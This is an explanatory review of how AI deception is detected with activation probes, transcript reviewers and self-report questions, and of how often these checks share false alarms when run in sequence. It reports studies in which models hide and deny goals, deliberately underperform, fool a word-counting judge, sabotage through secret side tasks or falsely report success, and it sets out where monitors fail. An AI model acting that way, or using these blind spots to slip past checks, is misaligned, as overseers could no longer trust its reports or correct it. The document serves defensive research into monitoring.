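The *h*s are activations, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting sets the weights so that deceptive texts score high and honest texts score low, and it does not change the model. To check a new transcript, the developer applies the same weights to its activations, often averaging over the tokens of the reply, and flags the transcript if the score exceeds a threshold.

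Developers usually set a probe's threshold on ordinary text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) set it so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to everyday requests. This step is easy to get wrong. The paper reports a discrepancy in the calibration code for a well-known 2025 probe, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

A probe can also use the model's response to a question about its own earlier answer. Cooney and colleagues trained one on the activations at the "yes" or "no" that follows "Did you lie?", because they expected the question to make any lie easier to detect.

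### How behavioural checks work

A transcript reviewer is a second language model that reads the record and grades it. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro, which rated its confidence that the subject had lied from 0 to 10, and they counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. It could read the subject's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) but not the system prompt (the opening instructions), which might have contained an order to lie. Other reviewers see only the subject's actions.

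A developer can instead ask the model being tested a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The simplest version accepts the reply as true. A finer-grained version compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold.

OpenAI has trained models to report on themselves. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "confession" that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the objectives the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model being trained keeps the reward for its original answer even if it confesses to cheating. Barak and colleagues expect this to work because admitting a known fault is easier than inventing a convincing denial.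 The judge does not need the true answer, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks.

One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model being tested learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all such failures. Confessions failed more often when the original fault came from confusion. A confessing model also has access to the activations behind its original answer, so its confession may draw on the same internal information as a probe.

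### The FIBS study

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, which they believe is the largest deception dataset so far. They aimed to detect knowing falsehoods, which occur when the model's final reply asserts something the model believes to be false. This definition ignores intent and excludes statements that are true but misleading. It also covers true statements that the model wrongly believes to be false.

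Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The transcript may contain clear proof, such as a file the model has just read. The model may give one answer consistently until someone adds a pressure or incentive to change it. Or its training may have required it to absorb the belief. They call a falsehood "contextual" if the transcript supplies the proof and "introspective" if the evidence comes from elsewhere.

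Nearly all the training data is contextual, because contextual labels do not depend on which model is being tested. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. The label depends on the last reply, so a truthful admission of an earlier lie counts as honest. Half of the transcripts are labelled honest.

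The team trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small neural network that compares activations across tokens and layers. To score a transcript, they usually add a follow-up question, fill in each of the two possible replies, and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction removes any effect of the surrounding text that raises both scores.

AI researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is the same measure as the accuracy index in the polygraph review.

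The first test used SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent does a task with software tools. In half of the 700 runs per model, the agent also had instructions to do a secret side task, and the detectors had to identify the steps that served it. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best reviewer that saw only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

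These small gaps in AUROC can correspond to large gaps in practice, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no screener would use. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a reviewer based on another model, Kimi K3. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 97.9% that detected 57% of falsified records of agents' work at a 2% false positive rate, but only 19% at 1%.

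The comparison with reviewers has limits. The reviewers could not read the agents' reasoning, which often reveals a secret task. Commercial models did worse than they might have because their providers blocked many of the requests. The team set each detector's threshold on the test data, so its false positive rate on new transcripts could differ from 1%.

### Identical denials

A probe has the clearest advantage with introspective lies. Suppose two models deny having a certain hidden goal, in the same words, and only one of them has it. A reviewer who sees only the denials must give both the same score, because the text has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so is no evidence either way. The models' activations can still differ, because training gave one of them the goal.

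Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They removed the reasoning and compared each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. One version steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs. The probe caught 94% of that version's false denials at a false positive rate of 3% (the paper gives 2% elsewhere). The AUROC was above 90% on five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that underperformed at maths.

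Even the Bird Labs result would need confirmation where such lies are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, if a detector catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest denials, only about 3% of the denials it flags are lies. A reviewer cannot confirm a flag if honest and false denials read alike, but a follow-up question might provide the confirmation. Hollinsworth and colleagues also scored each denial by the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3% over the eight versions, against 90.8% for the probe.

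The hidden-goal test cannot show whether the probe and a reviewer with access to the reasoning make the same mistakes, because the team kept only the lies that such a reviewer flagged and the honest denials that it passed. This removed every case that the reviewer misjudged.

Earlier probes did much worse on seven of these eight goals. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing. Their follow-up probe had a median of 0.81 on models told to lie and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The well-known 2025 probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The newer results suggest that larger and more varied training data helps, though AUROC and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable.

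Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is mostly artificial, that only 5.5% of it includes reasoning, and that other models wrote almost all of it. They expect false positives to be a problem in real deployments. They also warn that a probe may miss a harmful goal that belongs to a persona the model is not using. For example, when its instructions described the user as a free customer, the Bird Labs version behaved normally but still denied the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials.

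### What could make both checks flag an honest answer

A probe and a self-report can share errors most directly when both use the same question, because both then depend on how the model interprets it. Asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", an agent that installed a missing software package to finish its task could honestly answer yes, and the probe might react to the same thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that broad questions like this one produced false positives in BashArena's long runs, so they asked about a hidden side task instead. They also found that the wording could change a probe's AUROC by up to 33 points on the smallest model, but by no more than 6 on larger models of the same family. The probe and the self-report have similar AUROCs, which is consistent with their using the same information, but two equally accurate detectors can still err on different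 cases. Their false positives may coincide, but this is conjecture until someone counts how many they share.

Role-play is better studied, at least for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers and used them to test probes from earlier research. Most probes did well when the false answers followed the persona's instructions and the true ones followed the assistant's, but a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. The team therefore placed both answers after the persona's instructions. The table gives the AUROCs for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B.

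| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same persona instructions |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Role-played lies | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Facts, including answers that disobey instructions (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the true answer as more deceptive than the false one. One likely reason is that a true answer disobeys an instruction to play a flat-earther. In a separate test, von Klinski and colleagues made the correct answer break a formatting rule and the wrong answer follow it. Nearly all the older probes scored far below 0.5, including the follow-up probe, which scored 0.14. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data.

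A self-report would plausibly share this error. If a model playing a flat-earther is asked whether it lied when it called the Earth round, it may well stay in character and say yes. An outside reviewer would probably recognise the statement as true. If so, a reviewer would be better than a self-report to pair with a follow-up probe, but von Klinski and colleagues tested only probes.

Probes and reviewers may both wrongly flag honest talk about deception, such as a summary of a fraud trial, but this is mostly conjecture. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that either check might learn to detect explicit language about deceiving people instead of deception itself. The FIBS training data partly guards against this by labelling truthful admissions of earlier lies as honest, so a probe trained on it cannot succeed by reacting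 whenever a conversation contains a lie. A reviewer that grades the whole transcript could still flag the admission because of the earlier lie. A developer could test for shared errors of this kind with little effort by running both checks on news reports, novels and legal summaries that a model has condensed accurately.

Sincere mistakes should make the two checks disagree. A reviewer that knows the right answer may mistake an error for a lie, while a probe that detects the subject's beliefs should not flag it. But some probes partly track how likely the model was to produce the answer. When von Klinski and colleagues used examples where the false answer was more likely, one older probe's AUROC fell to 0.40 and several others scored between 0.59 and 0.72. Such a probe might flag an honest but hesitant guess, and the reviewer might flag it too if it was wrong, though this is a hypothesis.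 The confession results suggest the opposite for self-reports, since a confused model tends not to report its failure.

Training labels are another possible link, because language models now write much of the material that probes learn from. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to filter their labels and estimated that 0.74% were wrong. They based that estimate on the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so it leaves out any mistakes that Fable 5 and the filters share. If the labelling model regularly mistakes blunt sarcasm for lying, for example, the probe will learn the same mistake, and a reviewer based on a similar model will agree with it. Although the use of model-written labels is well documented, its effect on the overlap between a probe's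 mistakes and a reviewer's is not.

### Falsehoods that the model believes

If a model states a falsehood it believes, a good probe will find no sign of a lie, and a truthful self-report will contain no admission of one. A reviewer that shares the mistake will also pass the statement. None of these checks has missed a lie, because the model did not knowingly state a falsehood. However, honesty checks do not protect people who rely on the answer from this kind of error.

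It can be hard to tell whether a model is lying or believes the false thing it says. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the instructions had probably changed its belief, so that "I am Qwen" was no longer a lie. There is similar doubt about the model that underperformed at maths. The probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 63%, until the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which raised the AUROC to 93%. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that, without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal.

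Von Klinski and colleagues instead count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even when the statement fits the role the model is playing, because the harm to users can be the same. By that standard, an in-character falsehood that passes both checks is a shared miss. A programme has to choose one of these definitions before measuring anything, because the choice changes both the sensitivities of the checks and the base rate.

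Misleading statements that are literally true are a clearer gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect them, and a model asked "Did you respond truthfully?" can answer yes without lying. A reviewer who looks for misleading omissions could catch some of these cases, but this would not help under the series rule, because the probe would already have cleared them. A model that can defeat both checks would also cause shared misses.

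A probe can catch political falsehoods that a reviewer might miss. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that a reviewer with the same training would let these answers pass. Their probes separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model tested.

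### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer might use one language model to review transcripts and another to confirm its findings, hoping that models from different companies will make mistakes on different cases. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it comes mainly from other tasks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Wrong answers matched more often when the same company had built both models, and also when the two models were more accurate, even if different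 companies had built them.

These percentages are not second-stage false positive rates. A lie test has only one wrong verdict on an honest transcript, so two tests that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same transcript. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that captures this, called error consistency:

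κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree here if both are right or both are wrong. If each has error rate *e* and they err together at rate *j*, the observed agreement is 1 − 2*e* + 2*j* and the chance agreement is 1 − 2*e* + 2*e*². The formula simplifies to (*j* − *e*²)/(*e*(1 − *e*)), which is φ. Goel and colleagues extended the formula to use the models' probabilities and to treat different wrong answers as disagreements.

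They applied the extended measure to 130 models on two benchmarks and compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, so a programme that picks the two best models may also be picking two with unusually similar errors. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of others. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

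Both studies used models that are now old, but newer work finds the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two kinds of judge, much like a cheap screen and an expensive confirmatory test. The cheap kind was a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The expensive kind was a language model that reasons before it answers, and the study used three of these. All the models judged 5,003 items, such as whether an essay met a certain criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human ones. When a decision model called Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Although the two kinds of model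 are designed differently, sending the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model added at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge.

Choosing models from different families may not prevent this. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, by 10.3 percentage points if they shared a pre-training lineage and by 11.6 points if they did not. That conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding for models from the same company, so family is at best an unreliable guide to which models share errors. The overlap also depends on the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84% and the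 best single model on 90.5%.

Kohli's is the one study that separated out the effect of shared difficulty, and hard items accounted for only about 7% of the gap in accuracy between its nine-model panel and a panel with independent errors. The error correlation (φ) between pairs of its models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.39. If two transcript reviewers each had a false positive rate of 5% and their errors on honest transcripts had that average correlation, the second would repeat 42% of the first one's false alarms, and the PPV in the running example would be 3.7%. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's models were doing a different task and were wrong about a third of the time.

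Changing the method may reduce shared errors more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks an argument one step at a time with two language models that judged arguments as a whole. For each pair of these methods, 14% to 36% of the errors made by either were made by both. If the two methods in a pair make equally many errors, each repeats about a quarter to a half of the other's. The evidence is limited, because only 15 problems caused any errors.

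None of these studies measured how often an activation probe and a reviewer make the same mistakes. They do suggest that combining a reviewer with a probe is more promising than combining two reviewers, because a probe can use information about the subject that is not in the transcript.

### When the labels are wrong

Counting the false positives that probes and behavioural checks share requires transcripts known to be honest. But Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet reliably label AI deception, because it depends on what a model believes and intends.

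Smith and colleagues describe three difficulties. A model may deceive by reflex, without aiming to mislead anyone, as when it has been trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Instructions may change what a model believes, as in the Qwen example. And a model may treat a test as fiction. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent who falsely assures the President that a facility is secure. It wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, even describing the agent's posture. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, but they doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

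Labels like this one can determine whether two checks seem to share errors. In the earlier example, where 999 honest transcripts had a feature that set off every lie check, a pair of checks had a φ of 0.19 and a PPV of 6.5%. If that feature is role-play and the developer decides that role-played falsehoods are lies, φ drops to zero and the PPV rises to 87%, although both checks flag the same transcripts as before.

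Labelling mistakes can also make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two checks make independent errors, but 0.74% of the test transcripts labelled honest are really lies, the same as the estimated share of wrong labels in FIBS. Good checks will usually both flag a lie, so most of these transcripts will look like shared false positives. With the usual error rates, the developer would measure a φ of 0.10 instead of zero and expect a PPV of about 9% instead of 24.5%. Some of the overlap that Rao and Callison-Burch found may have a similar cause. On most of their graded scales, the language models and Jev were all stricter than the human raters, which might reflect a different reading of the scale.

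Labels can hide shared errors too. If a language model similar to the reviewer writes the labels, both may mistake the same honest transcript for a lie, and a probe that also flags it will be scored as correct. If the labels are based on a model's chain of thought, deception that the model never writes down is labelled honest, and any check that reads the same reasoning has an advantage. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage partly explains why their reviewer was the only one of four detectors to remain strong on models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

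A developer can reduce the problem by measuring false positives on transcripts where a lie is very unlikely, such as routine answers that a person has checked against the facts. These transcripts leave out the fiction, role-play and ambiguous instructions that seem most likely to cause errors in both checks. For those cases, the developer can have people label the transcripts without seeing either check's result, and report the overlap in the two checks' errors under each reasonable definition of a lie.

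## Running AI honesty checks in sequence

Developers already pass AI conversations from a cheap check to an expensive one, but the systems with published results mostly look for harmful requests and dangerous actions, not lies. Their results show how much money a sequence can save but give less information about how often both checks flag the same honest case.

### Cheap checks in front of expensive ones

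*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An activation probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier, a smaller language model trained to recognise such requests. The system adds the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the total is too high. Anthropic ran it on real traffic for a month without enforcing its refusals. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it used about one-fortieth as much compute as a classifier that reads every exchange.

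Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false positive rate. Results from earlier versions suggest that the sequence mainly saved money. A single classifier that read everything refused 0.038% of traffic, and a two-stage version refused 0.036%, although it also used a newer model in the second stage. When the second check is accurate enough by itself, the first check only has to avoid dismissing dangerous cases, and false positives that both checks share do little harm. Honesty checks are not that accurate, so a developer needs the second check to clear the first one's false alarms.

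Google DeepMind uses a different design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The margins of error were wide, and the comparison depends on the researchers' decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

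This design saves money by not checking the highest-scoring transcripts a second time. When lies are rare, a second check is most needed for those transcripts, because most of the ones a probe flags confidently may still be honest.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also send uncertain cases to a language model. Their probe looks for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and uses about a millionth of the computing power of a language-model monitor. They send the monitor the cases closest to the probe's median score, then average the probe's and monitor's scores. With some monitors, this matched the accuracy of having the monitor check every case while using a half to a third of the computing power, but it did not improve on the strongest monitor.

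The median works as a dividing line because half of the test cases are high-stakes. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, the median transcript is an ordinary honest one, and the same rule would run the resource-intensive check on transcripts that nobody suspects.

The rule for combining checks matters as much as the routing. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that detect invented citations, which is a matter of accuracy rather than honesty. One tool looks up each reference in three sources. When it flags references missing from any source, it catches 83.5% of invented references but wrongly flags 72.9% of real ones. When it flags only those missing from all three, the figures fall to 25.1% and 4.9%. The published rates imply that a single source wrongly flags 33% of real references on average. If the sources' errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag the same real reference at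 most 3.5% of the time, compared with the observed 4.9%.

### What these systems reveal about shared errors

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes and language models make different types of error, because averaging their scores raised the AUROC. The increase shows only that the errors do not coincide completely. For example, if two tests each have an AUROC of 92%, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 among both honest and deceptive cases, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of 95%. But if each test flags 5% of honest cases, each also flags about a quarter of the other's false alarms.

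Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, so the result mainly concerns attempts that both checks miss. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The number of false alarms from running both checks in sequence depends on how many of those requests the classifier would also flag.

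*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of φ. It tests gates that block dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a company's database. One gate is a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others are language models. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. They missed 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a language model, which is about what independent errors would produce. On a stricter definition of a miss, the median φ was 0.43 between two language models and 0.01 between the rules and a language model.

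Yang's result supports pairing checks that work in different ways. Because any gate can block an action, the stack follows the parallel rule, and its weakness is dangerous actions that every gate misses. The gates' errors could overlap more or less on honest cases than on dangerous ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, makes a similar point about false alarms. It describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency", though it bases this on a formula rather than measurements.

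*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five language models on finding attacks in computer logs and found some shared false alarms. In one version of the test, at least four of the models raised the same false alarm only 19 times. That low count is encouraging, but even a few shared errors may reflect a correlation, because the models were picking suspicious items out of large logs, where independent errors would hardly ever coincide.

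*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combines a monitor of a model's internal features with a hand-written program that parses sentences, the closest in form to a probe with a behavioural check. Requiring both to raise an alarm produced no false positives. The paper attributes this to uncorrelated errors, but the parser had no false positives on its own, so the joint rate had to be zero whatever the correlation.

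Kramár and colleagues publish separate false positive rates for different kinds of content, and these suggest that the two checks' errors overlap somewhat. Their chosen probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are 0.3% and 14.1%. If such questions make up 5% of harmless traffic, each check has an overall false positive rate of about 1%. If their errors were independent overall, the checks would share 10 false positives per 100,000 harmless prompts. If their errors are independent only within each kind of content, they share 49. That is about five times as many, although the correlation between the checks' errors (φ) is only 0.04.

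| Source | What the checks look for | Evidence about overlap |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Higher AUROC when combined |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Help with weapons | Correlation of scores on jailbreak attempts |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for cyberattacks | Separate false positive rates by content |
| Yang | Dangerous actions by agents | φ among dangerous actions |
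| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Lies and secret side tasks | Separate error rates on the same steps |

Only the last row concerns honesty. No one seems to have published a measurement of φ between a deception probe and a behavioural check on honest transcripts, though developers may have made one privately. Measuring it would not be hard. In the FIBS study, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the same steps of the same runs to probes and to transcript reviewers, so anyone with both sets of scores could count the honest steps that both flag.

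### Why a high AUROC does not settle the PPV

An AUROC stays the same whether half of the cases are deceptive or one in 1,000. On BashArena, the best probe and the best reviewer, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, differed by only 0.4 points in AUROC. But at a 1% false positive rate on the same steps, the probe caught 73% of those from the sabotaged part of a run, and the reviewer caught 35%. If one step in 1,000 were of that kind, the PPV would be only 6.8% for the probe and half that, 3.4%, for the reviewer.

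At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. In their balanced tests, an alarm from either is right about 98% of the time. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, an alarm would be right about 4% of the time for the probe and 5% for the language model.

Results at a fixed alarm rate can mislead in the same way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have failed. These false reports may be lies or sincere mistakes. A simple detector based on word frequencies ran over 3,000 times faster than a language-model judge. When each flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false reports and the best judge found 13%. Half of the detector's alarms were correct, but these figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false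 report. If only one in 1,000 did, about 1.3% of the detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

### A probe followed by a behavioural check

In the Bird Labs test, the FIBS probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones. At those rates, it would flag 94 of the 100 deceptive transcripts in the running example and 2,997 of the 99,900 honest ones, giving a PPV of 3%.

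The second check is behavioural and is assumed to catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest transcripts. The values of φ in the table are also assumptions. The calculation further assumes that the checks err independently on deceptive transcripts, so about 85 of the 100 are flagged by both.

| φ among honest transcripts (assumed) | Share of the probe's false alarms that the check repeats | Honest transcripts that fail both | PPV |
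|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 150 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 521 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 893 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 1,636 | 5% |

Without a measured φ, a developer cannot tell whether an answer flagged by both checks has a one-in-three or a one-in-twenty chance of being a lie.

It may be easier to start from the PPV the developer wants. If half of the double positives are to be lies, the check can repeat at most 85 of the probe's 2,997 false alarms, or 2.8%. The check flags 5% of honest transcripts in general, so it would miss this target even if its errors were independent of the probe's. If only one double positive in ten needs to be a lie, the check can repeat up to about 25% of the probe's false alarms.

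### Alarms over many steps

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a monitor can score each one. If a single alarm flags the whole run, the developer is using the parallel rule, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each step. With a 1% false positive rate per step and independent errors, the monitor flags about 39% of honest 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, the PPV for runs would be only about 0.25% even if the monitor caught every deceptive one.

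Published error rates for agent monitors are often per step. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of honest steps raise an alarm, and one agent's BashArena runs averaged 66 steps. If errors were independent across steps, nearly half of honest runs of that length would raise at least one false alarm.

Errors within a run are unlikely to be independent, because the steps share a task, a user and a style. Correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer runs, but the total is still about 50 per 100 honest runs of 50 steps. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either every step of a run or none, only 1% of honest runs are flagged.

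Suppose instead that the monitor wrongly flags 8.2% of steps in a tenth of honest runs, perhaps those that involve passwords, and 0.2% of steps in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the monitor now flags 18% of honest runs instead of 39%. However, it flags nearly all of the runs that involve passwords. These make up more than half of the honest runs it flags, and they contain about four false alarms each. A reviewer who treated four alarms as four independent pieces of evidence would be most confident about the runs that the monitor handles worst.

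A better way to set the threshold is to take the highest score in each of many honest runs and choose a value that only 1% of those runs exceed. This accounts for correlation between steps, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it. If the steps are independent, it corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.02% per step. The developer should set separate thresholds for short and long runs, and should count runs rather than steps as the sample size.

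The second stage should then judge the whole run once, not each flagged step separately. A step that looks suspicious on its own may have an innocent explanation 20 steps earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw how much context matters when they checked their labels, which came from a language model that read one step at a time. When they asked the model the same question again, it kept at least 95% of its labels. When they also showed it the agent's reasoning and everything that had happened up to that step, it kept 83% on a representative sample from one benchmark and 52% on a set of hard cases. Many of the changed labels were for steps the model had first called undecidable.

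Adding a second check that sees more context does not guarantee a better verdict. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) simulated a sequence in which a language model checked a short stretch of an agent's work and passed uncertain cases to a check of a longer stretch. The sequence clearly beat the short check alone in only two of six settings, even though the researchers chose its thresholds on the test data, which favours the sequence.

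The reviewer also needs a precise question: did the agent tell the user or its overseers something it believed to be false, and did it correct this later? Ideally, the reviewer gives a first verdict before it sees which steps raised the alarm. If a run is too long for this to be practical, the developer can show the reviewer several stretches, including some that raised no alarm, without saying which are which.

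### A protocol for testing two checks

Before choosing a pair, the developer should write down what counts as a lie and list the honest content most likely to set off the probe. A suitable behavioural check handles this content well, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will. For example, when Yang added rules for cloud services to the text-matching gate, the gate's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of the cases that three language models together had missed. The type of lie also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single general probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could have raised it by 0.108, but only if the matches were chosen with hindsight.

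The developer must also decide how to interpret a refusal. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer, its provider's safety filter blocked about half of one agent's sabotage steps and 5% of the honest ones. A block is therefore evidence of sabotage, but counting every block as an alarm gives a false positive rate of at least 5%.

The honest cases should come from the model the developer will monitor, doing the same work it will do when monitored. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that reads text for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. It caught 89% of such cases when different models had written the deceptive and honest texts, but 2% when the same model had written both, because it had learned to tell the models apart.

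A probe's false positive rate depends as much on a text's content as on its authorship. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set their probe's threshold on chat unrelated to deception, as developers usually do. A false positive rate measured on such chat is a poor guide to the rate on harder content. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists honest confessions of earlier deception among the things that set off a probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probe reacted to the word "emergency" in a harmless question about using the emergency exit to collect a food delivery.

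The developer then runs the probe on the honest cases, runs the behavioural check on those the probe flags, and counts how many are flagged again for each type of content. About 200 false alarms from the probe are enough for a rough overall figure, but each important type needs its own sample. The next table is an invented example whose total roughly matches the φ = 0.2 row in the earlier table. It assumes that lies are equally common and equally easy to catch in every type of content.

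| Honest content | Share of transcripts | Probe's false positive rate | Share of those alarms that the check repeats | Honest transcripts that fail both | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 70% | 1% | 5% | 35 | 63% |
| Coding tasks | 20% | 4% | 10% | 80 | 17% |
| Fiction and role-play | 8% | 15% | 50% | 599 | 1% |
| Discussion of lying | 2% | 15% | 60% | 180 | 1% |
| All | 100% | 3% | 30% | 894 | 9% |

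The overall PPV of 9% describes none of the rows well. A double positive on a routine question is more likely than not a lie, while one on fiction is almost certainly a false alarm. The developer can also use the breakdown to see what to fix. If a different check for fiction and role-play repeated only 10% of the probe's false alarms there, the overall PPV would rise to 17%.

The pair must also do better than the probe alone with a stricter threshold. If the scores in the worked example follow normal distributions, a probe strict enough to catch only 85 of the 100 lies would wrongly flag about 780 honest transcripts. The pair flags 893 at a φ of 0.2, so the stricter probe would be more accurate and wouldn't need a second check. The pair does better only if φ is below about 0.17.

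Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so the developer should make this comparison on measured results. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes caught 93.6% of sabotage steps at a 5% false positive rate and 73.0% at 1%. Adding a second check after the looser threshold is therefore better than using the stricter threshold alone only if the check clears more than four-fifths of the false alarms and keeps at least 78% of the correct detections.

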